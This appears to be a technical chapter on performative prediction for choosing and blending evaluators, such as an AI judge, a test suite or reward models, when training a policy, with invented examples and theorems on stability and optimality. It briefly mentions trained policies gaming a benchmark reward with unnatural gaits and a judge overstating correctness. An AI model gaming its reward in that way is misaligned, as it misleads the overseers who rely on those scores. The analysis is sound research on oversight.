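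| The policy trained on | Error rate of A | Error rate of B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.25 |

Each row gives the decoupled risks for one way of training the policy. An evaluator's performative risk is its error rate on the policy it trained, which is 0.30 for A and 0.25 for B. A selector with trusted labels can fill in one row after one round of training by running both evaluators on the same outputs. To fill in the other row, it has to train the policy on the other evaluator.

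Suppose the selector starts with A. On the resulting outputs, A has an error rate of 0.30 and B has an error rate of 0.05, so the selector switches to B. The policy then adapts, and B's error rate rises to 0.25 while A's is 0.20, so the selector switches back to A and the cycle repeats forever. Neither choice is stable, because each evaluator does worse than the other on the outputs that result from selecting it. The selector's average error rate over the cycle is 0.275, which is higher than the 0.25 it would get by staying with B even though A appears better.

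Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split performative risk into two parts that explain the disappointment. *Learning* means doing well on the current data, and *steering* means moving the data to a distribution on which the loss is different. When the selector moves from A to B, learning cuts the error rate from 0.30 to 0.05, and steering then raises it by 0.20, to 0.25. The 0.05 figure was accurate, but only for tests that the policy had never trained on.

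A blend can do better than either evaluator alone. Assume that with weight w, a share w of the outputs resemble those of the policy trained on A, and the rest resemble those of the policy trained on B. On this mixture, the error rates are

A: 0.30w + 0.20(1 − w) = 0.20 + 0.10w

B: 0.05w + 0.25(1 − w) = 0.25 − 0.20w

Now let the selector consider scoring these same outputs with a different weight v. If the draw between A and B doesn't depend on which kind of output comes up, the decoupled risk is

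DPR(w, v) = v(0.20 + 0.10w) + (1 − v)(0.25 − 0.20w) = 0.25 − 0.20w + v(0.30w − 0.05)

Whether a higher v helps depends on the sign of 0.30w − 0.05. When w is below 1/6, this is negative and the selector would move all the weight to A. When w is above 1/6, it would move all the weight to B. At w = 1/6, changing the weights makes no difference, so the only stable blend is one-sixth A and five-sixths B. Both evaluators and the blend then have an error rate of 0.217.

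For the optimal blend, we set v equal to w first:

PR(w) = 0.25 − 0.25w + 0.30w²

The slope is −0.25 + 0.60w, which is zero at w = 5/12. The error rate there is 0.198, the lowest of any blend. But on the outputs this blend produces, A's error rate is 0.242 and B's is 0.167. A selector based only on those outputs would give all the weight to B, and the error rate would rise to 0.25 once the policy had adapted.

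The blend at w = 1/6 is stable, but every other weight would do equally well on the current outputs, so the data don't favor keeping it. From any other starting weight, a selector that always picks the best response jumps to pure A or pure B and enters the cycle. Repeated reselection can therefore fail to find a stable choice even when one exists.

The independent draw also matters. Suppose the team keeps two copies of the policy, one trained on A and one on B, and scores each copy with the evaluator that trained it. If one-sixth of the outputs come from the copy trained on A, the error rate is 0.30 × 1/6 + 0.25 × 5/6 = 0.258. Either evaluator alone would have an error rate of only 0.217 on the same outputs, so the selector has a reason to change.

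*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) defines a stable mixture of models in this linked way, comparing the average loss of each model on its own data with the loss of a single alternative on all the data. By that definition, no mixture of pure A and pure B is stable in this example. The blend at 1/6 still qualifies as a single choice, because the weight is part of the choice and the evaluator is drawn again for each output.

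### When the loss ignores the evaluator

Stability is an informative condition only if the loss depends on which evaluator the selector uses. Suppose the loss is a fixed score of the output, s(z), such as whether a program works. The decoupled risk is then

DPR(θ, θ′) = average of s(z) when z comes from D(θ)

The right-hand side does not depend on the alternative θ′, so every alternative does exactly as well as θ on the data θ produces. This holds for every θ, so every choice is stable. The performative risk can still differ between choices because D(θ) depends on θ, and the only useful question is which choice is optimal.

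Research on reward design usually takes this form. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) traces it to work by Singh, Lewis and Barto in 2009, which separated the reward an agent learns from and the *fitness* by which its designer judges the result. The best reward R is the one that maximises the average of

F(policy trained on R)

where F is the fitness. Because F scores only the trained policy, a selector can't compare two rewards by applying them to the same outputs. It has to train a policy on each. ORSO does this with its separate policies, while the payoff in LASeR depends on the chosen reward model's labels and so makes stability a real condition.

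Training a policy on each candidate reward can reveal large differences between the rewards. In one run reported in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, a language model wrote eight rewards for teaching a simulated robot arm to press a button. All eight passed the initial checks. The policy trained on the best reward succeeded 89% of the time, while the one trained on the worst never succeeded.

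A fixed score can still be a poor measure. On simulated walking and crawling tasks, 9 of 67 trained policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reward, and human raters found all 9 unnatural. The raters were two of the paper's authors, but a scripted policy that hopped backwards earned a comparable reward.

Choosing an evaluator by a fixed output score can also give a different result from choosing by its error rate. In the invented example, suppose that 60% of the programs are acceptable when the policy trains on A and 70% when it trains on B, and that the share is 0.70 − 0.10w for a blend with weight w on A. The share is then highest at a weight of 0, whereas the best weight for judging the programs correctly was 5/12. A team has to decide whether it wants better programs or more accurate judgments before it can call either weight optimal.

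### What the example takes for granted

The example assumes, as the basic theory does, that the response map is fixed. As Kehrenberg and colleagues describe it, the environment responds to each model as if it were the first one deployed. Without this assumption, we need a theory with memory.

The shape of the map is a separate assumption. The outputs really are a w-mixture if the team keeps two copies of the policy and sends a share w of the prompts to the copy trained on A. They generally aren't if the team trains one policy on the weighted average of the two scores. Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba (2026), in *PoEM*, use a standard result about training with a KL penalty to show what happens instead. If each policy fully optimises its reward, with the same starting model and the same penalty, the probability of an answer under the blended reward is proportional to

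(probability under the policy trained on A)ʷ × (probability under the policy trained on B)¹⁻ʷ

This product gives more weight to answers that are reasonably likely under both policies. Suppose one policy writes answer x 69% of the time, y 1% and z 30%, while the other writes x 1%, y 69% and z 30%. An equal mixture writes z 30% of the time, but the product formula gives 64%. If z is a kind of answer on which A and B have unusual error rates, the four numbers in the table are not enough to predict how the blend will perform. The formula has some practical support, since Hamidieh and colleagues found in tests on small language models that predictions based on the product recovered most of the reward gained by training on combined rewards.

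Without a penalty, the policy can change abruptly. Xu (2025), in *The Policy Cliff*, proves that a tiny change in the reward can make the optimal policy jump when several actions are nearly tied. Suppose every prompt has one answer worth a point to A and another worth a point to B. As w rises past ½, the policy that maximises the blended score switches from always writing B's answer to always writing A's.

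With this map and the same four error rates, no blend is stable. When the weight is above ½, B has the lower error rate on the outputs, and when it is below ½, A does. If ties go to A's answer, the optimal weight is ½, with an error rate of 0.175. Changing the response map has removed the stable blend and moved the optimal one, although each evaluator is as accurate on each kind of output as before. Farina and Perdomo recall a similar case from the original paper, in which the outcome is 1 if the prediction is at most ½ and 0 otherwise. Retraining then alternates between predictions of 0 and 1 forever, even though every prediction in between is available. Xu also proves that rewarding the policy for keeping its answers varied makes it respond gradually but somewhat reduces the reward it earns.

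The example also assumes that the policy adapts fully before the selector chooses again. If the selector checks too early, it measures a policy that is still adapting, and its figures may match neither row of the table. Short trials would have misled a selector in this way in the experiments by Wang and colleagues.

Finally, someone has to supply the trusted labels, which must cover the outputs the policy writes after it has adapted. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) did this for mathematics, training a small model with an AI judge built by their own company. In each run with the judge, they also checked every answer against an answer key but did not use the key in training. This let them measure the judge's errors on the policy's outputs as those outputs changed. When they trained on problems that the starting model mostly failed, the judge gave the answers an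 average 28% probability of being correct, but only 17% were correct.

A developer with an answer key can measure the judge's error rate, but needs the judge less, since they could train on the key directly. For essays or long pieces of research, the labels might have to come from people or a stronger model. If those labelers share A's blind spots, they will make some of the same mistakes as A, and A's measured error rate will be too low.

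## When does repeated reselection settle down?

Suppose the trusted labels are sound and the selector follows the obvious routine. It measures every available choice on the policy's current outputs, adopts the best one, waits for the policy to adapt, and measures again. In the example with the AI judge and the test suite, this routine switches back and forth forever. Perdomo and colleagues found conditions under which it has to settle. They call the routine *repeated risk minimisation*, or simply retraining, because they had predictive models in mind:

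θₜ₊₁ = the θ′ that minimises DPR(θₜ, θ′)

A performatively stable choice is one that this rule leaves unchanged.

### The retraining theorem

The theorem makes three assumptions. The loss must be γ-strongly convex, which means that its graph curves upwards at least as sharply as the parabola γθ²/2. It must also be β-smooth, which means that its slope with respect to θ changes by at most β when either θ or the data point moves by one unit. Finally, the response map must have sensitivity ε, which means that the distance between the data distributions produced by two choices is at most ε times the distance between the choices. Perdomo and colleagues measure the distance between distributions with the earth mover's distance, which is the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other.

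If ε is below γ/β, there is exactly one stable choice, and retraining converges to it from any starting point. In each round, the remaining distance shrinks to at most ρ times what it was, where

ρ = εβ/γ

The proof is easiest to follow when the choice is a single number and the minima lie inside its allowed range. Take two starting choices, θ and θ′, and let G(θ) and G(θ′) be what retraining picks next. On data from θ, the average loss has its minimum at G(θ), so its slope is zero there. Strong convexity makes the slope change by at least γ per unit, so by the time we reach G(θ′) its size is at least γ|G(θ) − G(θ′)|. On data from θ′, the slope at G(θ′) is zero. The two slopes therefore differ at that point by at least γ|G(θ) − G(θ′)|. Only the data can cause this difference. The data moved by at most ε|θ − θ′|, and smoothness limits the effect on the slope to β times that distance, so

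γ|G(θ) − G(θ′)| ≤ βε|θ − θ′|

Dividing by γ shows that one round of retraining multiplies the distance between any two choices by at most ρ. When ρ is below 1, repeated retraining converges to the same choice from every starting point.

The biased coin from the previous section behaves this way. The best forecast for the data that θ produces is μ + εθ, so with μ = ε = 0.2, retraining from 0 gives 0.2, 0.24 and 0.248, and each round closes four-fifths of the remaining gap to 0.25. Progress is much slower when ρ is close to 1. At ρ = 0.99, halving the gap can take 69 rounds. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that retraining reaches the stable point only in the limit, so in practice people stop once the updates fall below a threshold. A small update can mislead a selector when ρ is 0.99, because the remaining distance may be a hundred times as large.

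*Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (2024) proves a tight bound on how fast methods that use only the latest data can converge, and shows that methods that also train on data from earlier rounds can converge faster than that bound allows.

Data that the selector can't influence also make settling easier. In *Partially Performative Prediction*, Lee and Zrnic (2026) let a share α of the data come from an outside source. The shrinking factor then becomes (1 − α)εβ/γ, so if half the data come from outside, retraining can settle with twice the sensitivity. But if the outside source drifts, the stable point moves too, and retraining lags behind it. Lee and Zrnic bound the total loss from this lag by a constant plus a multiple of the distance the stable point has travelled.

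### What goes wrong without each assumption

Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining can fail if any of the assumptions is missing. Their example without strong convexity uses the loss βyθ, with θ between −1 and 1 and an outcome y that equals εθ. When θ is positive, so is y, and the lowest loss is at θ = −1. Choosing θ = −1 makes y negative, which moves the lowest loss to θ = 1. Retraining therefore alternates between −1 and 1 forever, however small ε is. There is a stable choice at θ = 0, but retraining reaches it only if it starts there.

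The two-evaluator example fails for the same reason. For any fixed set of outputs, the error rate of a blend is linear in its weight, so the selector always chooses pure A or pure B. The curvature γ is therefore zero, and no positive sensitivity is below γ/β. Any selector that judges a blend by the average error rate of its evaluators has a linear loss, so the retraining theorem gives no guarantee for it, even if the policy barely responds.

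Without smoothness, a small change in the data can move the minimum a long way. The counterexample here uses the loss C·max(−1, yθ) + (γ/2)(θ − 1)², where C is very large and y is again εθ. Retraining from θ = 2 alternates between 2 and −1/(2ε), so the swings get wider as the response ε gets weaker.

Perdomo and colleagues give an example of a response that is too strong, using the squared error of a forecast θ when the outcome is 1 + εθ. Here β equals γ, so the threshold is ε = 1. At ε = 1, the outcome is always one more than the forecast, so no stable forecast exists and retraining raises the forecast by one each round. At ε = 2, a forecast of −1 is stable, but retraining from 0 gives 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on.

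A response map with a sudden jump has no finite sensitivity. In the earlier example, the outcome flips at ½, so retraining alternates between 0 and 1 and no single prediction is stable. Farina and Perdomo argue that such jumps are common because people act on thresholds. Schools often give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating is below a cutoff, and data from Wisconsin show a jump in actual graduation at that cutoff. A policy that switches all its answers when the weight on an evaluator passes ½ would also create a jump.

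### Smaller steps and penalties

A selector can avoid some of these cycles by moving only part of the way. Perdomo and colleagues also study repeated gradient descent, which takes one step downhill on the current data and then lets the data respond. In the two-evaluator example, the slope of the error rate is 0.30w − 0.05, so a step of size 1 gives

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − (0.30wₜ − 0.05) = 0.70wₜ + 0.05

Starting from A alone, the weight on A goes from 1 to 0.75, 0.575 and 0.453, and converges to the stable blend at 1/6. The same error rates produced a cycle earlier. The convergence theorem for gradient descent also requires strong convexity, so this result depends on the numbers in the example. The weight converges because putting more weight on A makes A less accurate relative to B. If more weight made A more accurate relative to B, small steps would move the weight all the way to 0 or 1.

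A penalty can also create the missing curvature. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) gives the example of a video service whose predictions of watch time affect what people watch. Suppose watch time equals a times the quality of the video plus b times the prediction. Without a penalty, retraining on squared error converges only if b is between −1 and 1. Adding δ times the square of the prediction to the loss divides every update by 1 + δ, so retraining converges whenever |b| is below 1 + δ, and a large enough δ ensures this for any b.

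The drawback is that the penalty changes where retraining settles. With a = 1, b = 2 and δ = 4, the predictions converge to one-third of each video's quality. The stable prediction for the original loss is minus the quality, which would rank the videos in reverse. The penalised result is more useful here, but it isn't stable under the original loss. Similarly, if the selector in the two-evaluator example adds 0.3(v − ½)² to the error rate, retraining settles at a weight of 0.39 instead of 1/6. On the resulting outputs, B's error rate is 0.172 and A's is 0.239, so a selector that dropped the penalty would start switching again.

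Hardt shows that two rounds of retraining are enough to calculate the stable point when the response is linear and doesn't change over time. In the coin forecasts 0, 0.2 and 0.24, the second change is one-fifth of the first, so ε is 0.2 and the stable forecast is 0.2/(1 − 0.2) = 0.25. A language model's response to a new evaluator is unlikely to be so regular.

### Why a single stable choice can be hard to find

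If retraining fails when ρ is above 1, other methods are also unlikely to find a stable choice efficiently in general. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that finding an approximately stable point is PPAD-complete once ρ is slightly above 1, even when the loss is a squared distance and the data respond linearly.

PPAD is a class of search problems in which a solution is certain to exist but may be very hard to find. The standard example is an enormous network of one-way streets in which every junction has at most one street leading in and one leading out. If you are given a junction where a route begins, the route must end at another junction, but following it there could take an exponential number of steps. A PPAD-complete problem is one of the hardest in the class, so an efficient method for solving it would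 yield efficient methods for all the others, but no such method is known. Finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone, is another PPAD-complete problem.

Anagnostides and colleagues show how a mild-looking response can hide a hard problem. Take any continuous function T that maps the set of possible choices into itself. If the set is convex, closed and bounded, some choice θ must satisfy T(θ) = θ, but finding it can be very hard. Now let the data that result from θ sit at the point

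(1 − λ)θ + λT(θ)

and let the loss be the squared distance between the choice and the data. The best choice for these data is the point where they sit, so θ is stable exactly when T(θ) = θ. If λ is small, the data stay close to θ and ρ can be barely above 1. A small λ also makes every choice nearly stable, so the problem is hard only if we ask for correspondingly high accuracy. When ρ exceeds 1 by a very small amount, roughly the fourth power of the accuracy required, Anagnostides and colleagues give an efficient algorithm.

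They also prove a limit that doesn't depend on any unproved assumption about PPAD. A method that learns only by trying a choice and seeing what retraining would pick next can need a number of trials exponential in the number of parameters.

These hardness results matter less for selectors that tune only a few weights, as most do. A blend of two evaluators has one free weight and a blend of four has three, so a selector can search a grid of blends if it has the time and compute to let the policy adapt to each. With as few as two parameters, the hardness proof applies only when the solution must be exponentially accurate, and no selector needs that much accuracy. The results are more worrying for a team that wants to find a stable reward model by adjusting the model's millions of internal parameters.

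### Settling on a mixture

A stable point may not exist, and finding one can be hard. Farina and Perdomo avoid both problems by accepting a stable mixture of choices, which no single choice can beat on the data the mixture produces.

A selector's regret is its total loss minus that of the best fixed choice on the same data. An algorithm is *no-regret* if its regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds T, even when an opponent sees each choice before deciding on the data. Farina and Perdomo prove that if a selector follows any deterministic no-regret algorithm, a mixture that gives equal weight to all its choices θ₁, …, θ_T is stable to within Regret/T. This holds for every response map, including those with sudden jumps.

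To see why, fix an alternative θ* and let zₜ be the data point that the selector observes after choosing θₜ. Write

aₜ = average of ℓ(z; θₜ) − ℓ(z; θ*) when z comes from D(θₜ)

âₜ = ℓ(zₜ; θₜ) − ℓ(zₜ; θ*)

Here aₜ is how much better the alternative would really have done in round t, and âₜ is how much better it did on the observed data point. The improvement that θ* offers over the whole mixture is the average of the aₜ, which splits into two terms:

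(1/T) Σ aₜ = (1/T) Σ (aₜ − âₜ) + (1/T) Σ âₜ

The differences aₜ − âₜ are sampling noise. A deterministic algorithm fixes θₜ before zₜ is drawn, so each difference has expected value zero whatever happened earlier. The average of the âₜ is at most Regret/T by the definition of regret. Therefore, no alternative improves on the mixture by more than Regret/T in expectation. The proof does not depend on how D responds. For losses that are bounded and do not change too steeply, a version of the theorem also holds with high probability in a single run, with some extra error terms that shrink as T grows.

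The speed depends on the loss. Let G be the steepest slope it can have and R the width of the range of choices. For convex losses, gradient descent with shrinking steps gives a mixture that is stable to within

(3/2)GR/√T

For γ-strongly convex losses, the bound improves to

(G²/2γ)(1 + log T)/T

The same bound holds for retraining on all the data collected so far, as long as the loss is strongly convex.

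For a blend of two evaluators, the slope of the loss on a single output is at most 1 in size and the weight lies between 0 and 1, so the convex bound is 1.5/√T. It therefore takes 22,500 rounds to guarantee an error rate within one percentage point of the best fixed weight's. A strongly convex loss with G = γ = 1 would need only about 340. These are worst-case figures with one labelled output per round. The earlier calculation, which used average error rates, came close to the stable blend within about ten steps. But the policy has to adapt in every round, so a guarantee that needs thousands of rounds is of little use to a developer training a large model.

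In a follow-up paper, *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) try to reduce the number of deployments needed. They note that a large social media platform may collect hundreds of thousands of data points a day but deploy a new model only a few dozen times a year. For convex losses, their algorithm finds a stable mixture in roughly d·log(1/accuracy) deployments, where d is the number of parameters. They also prove that, at high accuracy, no algorithm can do much better in the worst case.

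With a single weight, the method works much like binary search. At w = ½, A makes more errors than B, so the selector tries a lower weight. A also makes more errors at ¼, but B makes more at ⅛, so the stable weight lies between ⅛ and ¼. With more parameters, each deployment rules out some of the remaining choices. The algorithm then calculates a suitable mixture of the choices it has tried, without further deployments.

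A mixture of blends can be nearly stable even when no single blend is stable. In the earlier variant without a KL penalty, the policy switched abruptly from the answers B rates highest to those A rates highest as the weight passed ½. Just above ½, A's error rate is 0.25 higher than B's, and just below ½ it is 0.05 lower. If the selector uses a weight slightly above ½ one-sixth of the time and a weight slightly below ½ otherwise, these differences cancel, and no fixed weight does noticeably better on the combined outputs. The closer the two weights are to ½, the closer the mixture is to stable.

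### When the policy sees the draw

A selector may have to pick one evaluator at a time instead of blending their scores. Suppose it draws A with probability q and B otherwise, then keeps that evaluator long enough for the policy to adapt to it. The policy is now responding to the result of the draw, and the selector's average error rate is

0.30q + 0.25(1 − q) = 0.25 + 0.05q

Scoring all the same outputs with A would give an error rate of 0.20 + 0.10q, and scoring them all with B would give 0.25 − 0.20q. The mixture is stable only if neither rate is lower than the selector's own. The comparison with A requires q to be at least 1 and the comparison with B requires it to be at most 0, so no probability satisfies both. The shortfall is smallest, at about four percentage points, when q = 1/6, the mixture of two copies considered earlier.

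This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the theorem needs a deterministic no-regret algorithm and none exists for a menu of two. An opponent who sees each pick can make the chosen evaluator wrong and the other one right every time. After T rounds, the selector has made T errors, but at least one of the evaluators would have made no more than T/2. The standard algorithms for finite menus avoid this by picking at random. Their guarantees hold when the opponent knows the probabilities but not the result of the current draw. Here the policy adapts to that result before it produces the outputs, so those guarantees don't apply.

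The theorem covers blended weights because the selector then chooses the weight w itself, and can set it deterministically to any value from 0 to 1. The error rate is linear in w and therefore convex, so gradient descent is no-regret even if the policy knows w exactly. The algorithms for finite menus also become usable again if the selector uses their probabilities as blend weights instead of using them to pick an evaluator at random. In either case, the selector needs to know how both evaluators would have judged each output, not just the one it used.

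The closest published result to the visible draw is a counterexample in Farina and Perdomo's follow-up. The choice θ lies between 0 and 1, the data point z always equals the θ that was chosen, and the loss is 1 − (z − θ)². Every choice has the highest possible loss on its own data, and for any mixture of choices, either 0 or 1 does better by at least ¼. The range has no gaps, but the loss isn't convex. Together, the two examples show that a result that assumes nothing about the response may still need assumptions about the loss or the menu.

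In practice, whether a draw is visible depends on how long it lasts. LASeR changes reward models from batch to batch, probably too quickly for the policy to adapt fully to any of them, so the policy may respond mainly to how often each one is used, much as it would to a blend. A team that switches evaluators every few weeks is closer to the visible draw, and randomising the schedule won't give the team a stable mixture in an example like this one.

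### Do common algorithms prevent runaway loops?

Farina and Perdomo's theorem covers far more cases than earlier work, which usually required the data to respond weakly and smoothly. They present it as an explanation of why common procedures such as gradient descent don't produce runaway feedback loops, but it applies to fewer common procedures than that suggests.

Retraining on only the latest data is not a no-regret strategy. In the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, the squared error is 1 in every round, while always predicting ½ would have given an error of ¼ on the same outcomes. Retraining on the whole history does much better. Starting from 0, it predicts 1, ½, ⅔, ½, ⅗ and so on, approaching ½.

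Using the whole history isn't enough to get the guarantee for the two evaluators, because their loss has no curvature. A selector that always picks the evaluator with fewer errors on all outputs so far eventually uses A in one round out of six. It therefore falls about four percentage points short of any fixed weight, as the best random draw does, and the shortfall never shrinks. To get the guarantee, the selector would need to adjust a blend of the two evaluators gradually. Neural networks also have losses that are generally not convex in their parameters, so the regret bounds for gradient descent do not apply to them.

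The theorem also applies only to the average over all rounds. Individual choices may keep swinging while their mixture becomes stable, so a developer who deploys only the latest choice gets no guarantee from the theorem. To use the stable mixture, the developer would have to save the earlier choices and keep drawing from them at random.

"Runaway" here means only that a learner keeps retraining because some other model looks better on the latest data, which is the problem Farina and Perdomo study. Retraining can stop after the data have moved a long way. For example, if the forecast θ, whose outcome is 1 + 2θ, is restricted to between 0 and 10, retraining from 0 gives 1, 3, 7 and 10. It then stays at 10, because the outcome is now 21 and 10 is the closest forecast allowed. Gradient descent also ends at 10. The forecast is stable, but its error has grown from 1 to 11, and only the upper limit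 stopped it from growing further.

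## Is a settled choice a good choice?

A selector stops switching when no alternative beats its chosen evaluator, or blend of evaluators, on the current outputs. Another choice might still have a lower performative risk once the policy had adapted to it. How much lower depends on the shape of the loss and how strongly the policy responds.

### When stable choices are nearly optimal

Perdomo and colleagues prove that if the loss is strongly convex, every stable choice lies within a distance of

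2Lε/γ

of every optimal choice. As before, ε is the sensitivity of the response and γ is the curvature of the loss. L is the most that the loss can change when a data point moves by one unit. Unlike the retraining theorem, this result sets no upper limit on ε.

The proof is short. Let d be the distance between a stable choice and an optimal one. On the stable choice's data, the stable choice is the best available, so strong convexity makes the optimal choice worse by at least γd²/2. Switching to the optimal choice moves the data by at most εd, which can lower its loss by at most Lεd. The optimal choice ends up with a risk no higher than the stable one's, so the saving must cover the deficit:

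γd²/2 ≤ Lεd

Dividing by d gives the bound. The same argument limits the extra risk of the stable choice to Lεd − γd²/2, which is never more than (Lε)²/(2γ).

For the biased coin, ε is 0.2, γ is 2, and L is 1, because changing the outcome of the toss changes the loss by at most 1. The stable and optimal forecasts must therefore lie within 0.2 of each other, and they are 0.083 apart. The extra risk is 0.004, and it can be at most 0.01.

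The theorem gives no guarantee for the judge and the test suite, because their error rate is linear in the blend weight, which makes γ zero. Perdomo and colleagues suggest adding a quadratic penalty in such cases. With the penalty from the previous section, which pulled the weight towards ½, retraining settled at 0.39. The true error rate there is 0.198, almost the lowest possible, compared with 0.217 at the stable blend. This was partly luck, because ½ happens to be near the optimum.

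### A stable choice that is the worst one

The distance bound is useful only if it is smaller than the range of possible choices. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, construct a problem in which the only stable choice is also the worst choice available. The data point always sits at εθ, and the loss is

(γ/2)θ² − βθz

The first term is a cost for large choices, and the second rewards a choice for pointing the same way as the data. Let γ = β = 1 and ε = 0.75, with θ between −1 and 1. If θ produces the data and θ′ faces the test, then

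DPR(θ, θ′) = θ′²/2 − 0.75θθ′

This is lowest at θ′ = 0.75θ, so each round of retraining shrinks the choice by a quarter, and it approaches 0 from any starting point. Setting θ′ equal to θ gives

PR(θ) = −0.25θ²

The risk is 0 at the stable choice and −0.25 at either end of the range. (The loss in this example can be negative, and only differences matter.) Retraining therefore converges to the maximum of the performative risk.

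Each step looks like an improvement when the selector takes it. At θ = 1, the data are at 0.75, and moving to θ = 0.75 would lower the loss on those data from −0.25 to −0.281. But after the move, the data shift to 0.5625 and the loss rises to −0.141. Retraining accounts for the smaller penalty on a smaller choice but ignores that a smaller choice also lowers the data, which raises the loss. The distance bound of 1.5 rules out nothing here, because every choice in the range is within 1 of 0.

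The outcome changes with the strength of the response:

| Sensitivity ε | Where retraining from 0.5 ends | Risk there | Lowest possible risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0 | 0 | −0.25 |
| 1.5 | 1 | −1 | −1 |

In the last row, the response is too strong for the retraining theorem to apply, and the choice grows until it reaches the edge of the range, which happens to be optimal. Smooth convergence is therefore a poor guide to whether a selector's choice is good. A small ε doesn't show that the choice is good either, because the result depends on how ε compares with γ/β. If β were 100, retraining would converge to the worst choice even at ε = 0.0075.

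### The second threshold

In this example, the stable choice goes from best to worst when ε passes γ/(2β), which is half the threshold for retraining to converge. Miller and colleagues show that, more generally, the performative risk is strongly convex when ε is below γ/(2β) and one further condition holds. It then has a single lowest point, which a selector can reach by trying nearby choices and moving to those with lower risk. Between γ/(2β) and γ/β, retraining still converges, but the performative risk may curve downwards.

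The factor of two is easiest to see when the choice is a single number and everything varies smoothly. The curvature of the performative risk has three parts, two of which explain the factor. The first comes from changing the choice that faces the test, and strong convexity makes it at least γ. The second comes from the interaction between producing the data and facing the test, which can be as low as −εβ and counts twice. Retraining depends on the ratio of a single interaction to γ, so its threshold is twice as high.

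The remaining part comes from changing only the choice that produces the data. The further condition, *mixture dominance*, keeps this part from being negative. When one choice lies halfway between two others, the loss of any fixed choice on the halfway choice's data must be no higher than its loss on an equal mixture of the data from the other two. The same must hold for other proportions. Under this condition, the curvature of the performative risk is at least γ − 2εβ.

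The blend of the judge and the test suite satisfies mixture dominance exactly, because its outputs are assumed to be a mixture. With γ = 0, the theorem can't guarantee that the performative risk is convex, but here the risk does curve upwards. The theorem has to allow for the worst case, whereas in this blend the interaction is positive, because more weight on the judge makes the judge less accurate relative to the tests.

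Even when the performative risk is convex, the stable choice may not be optimal. In another example from Miller and colleagues, the data are centred on a fixed value m with a standard deviation of εθ, where θ is the choice, and the loss is half the squared distance between θ and the data. The stable choice is m, but the optimal one is m/(1 + ε²), because a smaller θ makes the data less scattered. Retraining doesn't account for this benefit because it uses only data that have already been produced. At ε = 0.4, which is below the threshold of 0.5, the stable choice has 16% more risk than the optimal one.

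### What the current outputs can't show

For oversight, the most troubling case is one where each evaluator is better at judging the outputs it has shaped. Suppose an AI judge, A, and a test suite, B, have these invented error rates:

| The policy trained on | Error rate of A | Error rate of B | Acceptable programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.20 | 60% |
| B | 0.15 | 0.05 | 75% |

A selector that starts with A finds that A makes half as many errors as B, so it keeps A, and it gets the same result at every later review. The labels are sound and the comparison is correct, but training on B would have produced more acceptable programs and more accurate judgments of them. The reviews can't reveal this because they only compare A and B on programs produced by training on A.

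Kehrenberg and colleagues explain that to check whether a choice is optimal, the selector would have to test every alternative on the data that alternative would produce. This takes one more round of training when there are two evaluators, but checking every possible blend requires a search.

Small experiments would not get this selector away from A. If the outputs of a blend are a mixture, as in the earlier example, the performative risk with weight w on A is

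PR(w) = 0.05 + 0.25w − 0.20w²

Moving a little weight from A to B raises the error rate, which stays above 0.10 until A's weight falls below ¼. The blend at w = ½ is also stable, but its error rate of 0.125 is higher than that of either evaluator alone.

The same limit applies to the standard sets of answers that developers usually use to measure a reward model's accuracy. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) cites several experiments in which training with a more accurate reward model did not necessarily produce a stronger language model.

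A selector can sometimes prove that a stable choice is optimal without trying the others. *Optimizing the Performative Risk under Weak Convexity Assumptions* (Zhao, 2022) compares how much worse each alternative does on the current data with the most it could gain by shifting the data. If the disadvantage is at least as large as the possible gain for every alternative, the stable choice is optimal. An error rate can change by at most the share of outputs that change. In the table, B trails A by ten percentage points on A's outputs, so A would be at least as good as B if switching to B could change no more than 10% of the outputs, but training usually changes far more than that.

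Zhao also points out that a stable choice is optimal whenever the lowest achievable loss is the same on every distribution of data. The stable choice already achieves that loss, and no alternative can do better on the data it would lead to. A selector has little reason to expect the lowest loss to be the same everywhere, because some policies produce outputs that are harder for every evaluator to judge. Farina and Perdomo list finding natural conditions under which stable choices are also optimal as an open problem.

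### Ruling out choices without trying them

A selector that wants the optimal choice has to learn how the policy responds to different evaluators, but it doesn't have to try them all. Jagadeesan, Zrnic and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Regret Minimization with Performative Feedback*, use the data from one choice to set limits on the performative risk of another. If the selector has tried θ, then for any untried θ′

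DPR(θ, θ′) − Lε|θ − θ′| ≤ PR(θ′) ≤ DPR(θ, θ′) + Lε|θ − θ′|

The selector can measure the decoupled risk by testing θ′ on the outputs it already has. The other term allows for how much those outputs could change if the selector switched to θ′. Together, the two terms give lower and upper limits on the risk of θ′ once it is chosen, which Jagadeesan and colleagues call *performative confidence bounds*. The selector can discard any choice whose lower limit is above another choice's upper limit.

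For the original pair of evaluators, the best blend gives the judge a weight of 5/12. Suppose the selector knows that changing the training weight by x changes the error rate of any fixed blend by at most 0.20x. It first trains on the judge alone. On those outputs, a blend with weight v on the judge has an error rate of 0.05 + 0.25v. The tests alone have an error rate of 0.05 there, so their error rate can't exceed 0.25 after the policy adapts to them. Any blend with v above 0.89 must have an error rate above 0.25 after the policy adapts to it, so the selector can discard these blends after one trial.

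Two more trials, at weights of ½ and 0, rule out all weights except those between 0.20 and 0.78. The best choice so far is ½, with an error rate of 0.200, and the true minimum is 0.198. Ruling out this many weights depends on knowing the figure of 0.20. If the selector knows only that the error rate can't change by more than the share of outputs that changes, it has to use a figure of 1. The same three trials then rule out only the weights below 0.05 and above 0.92.

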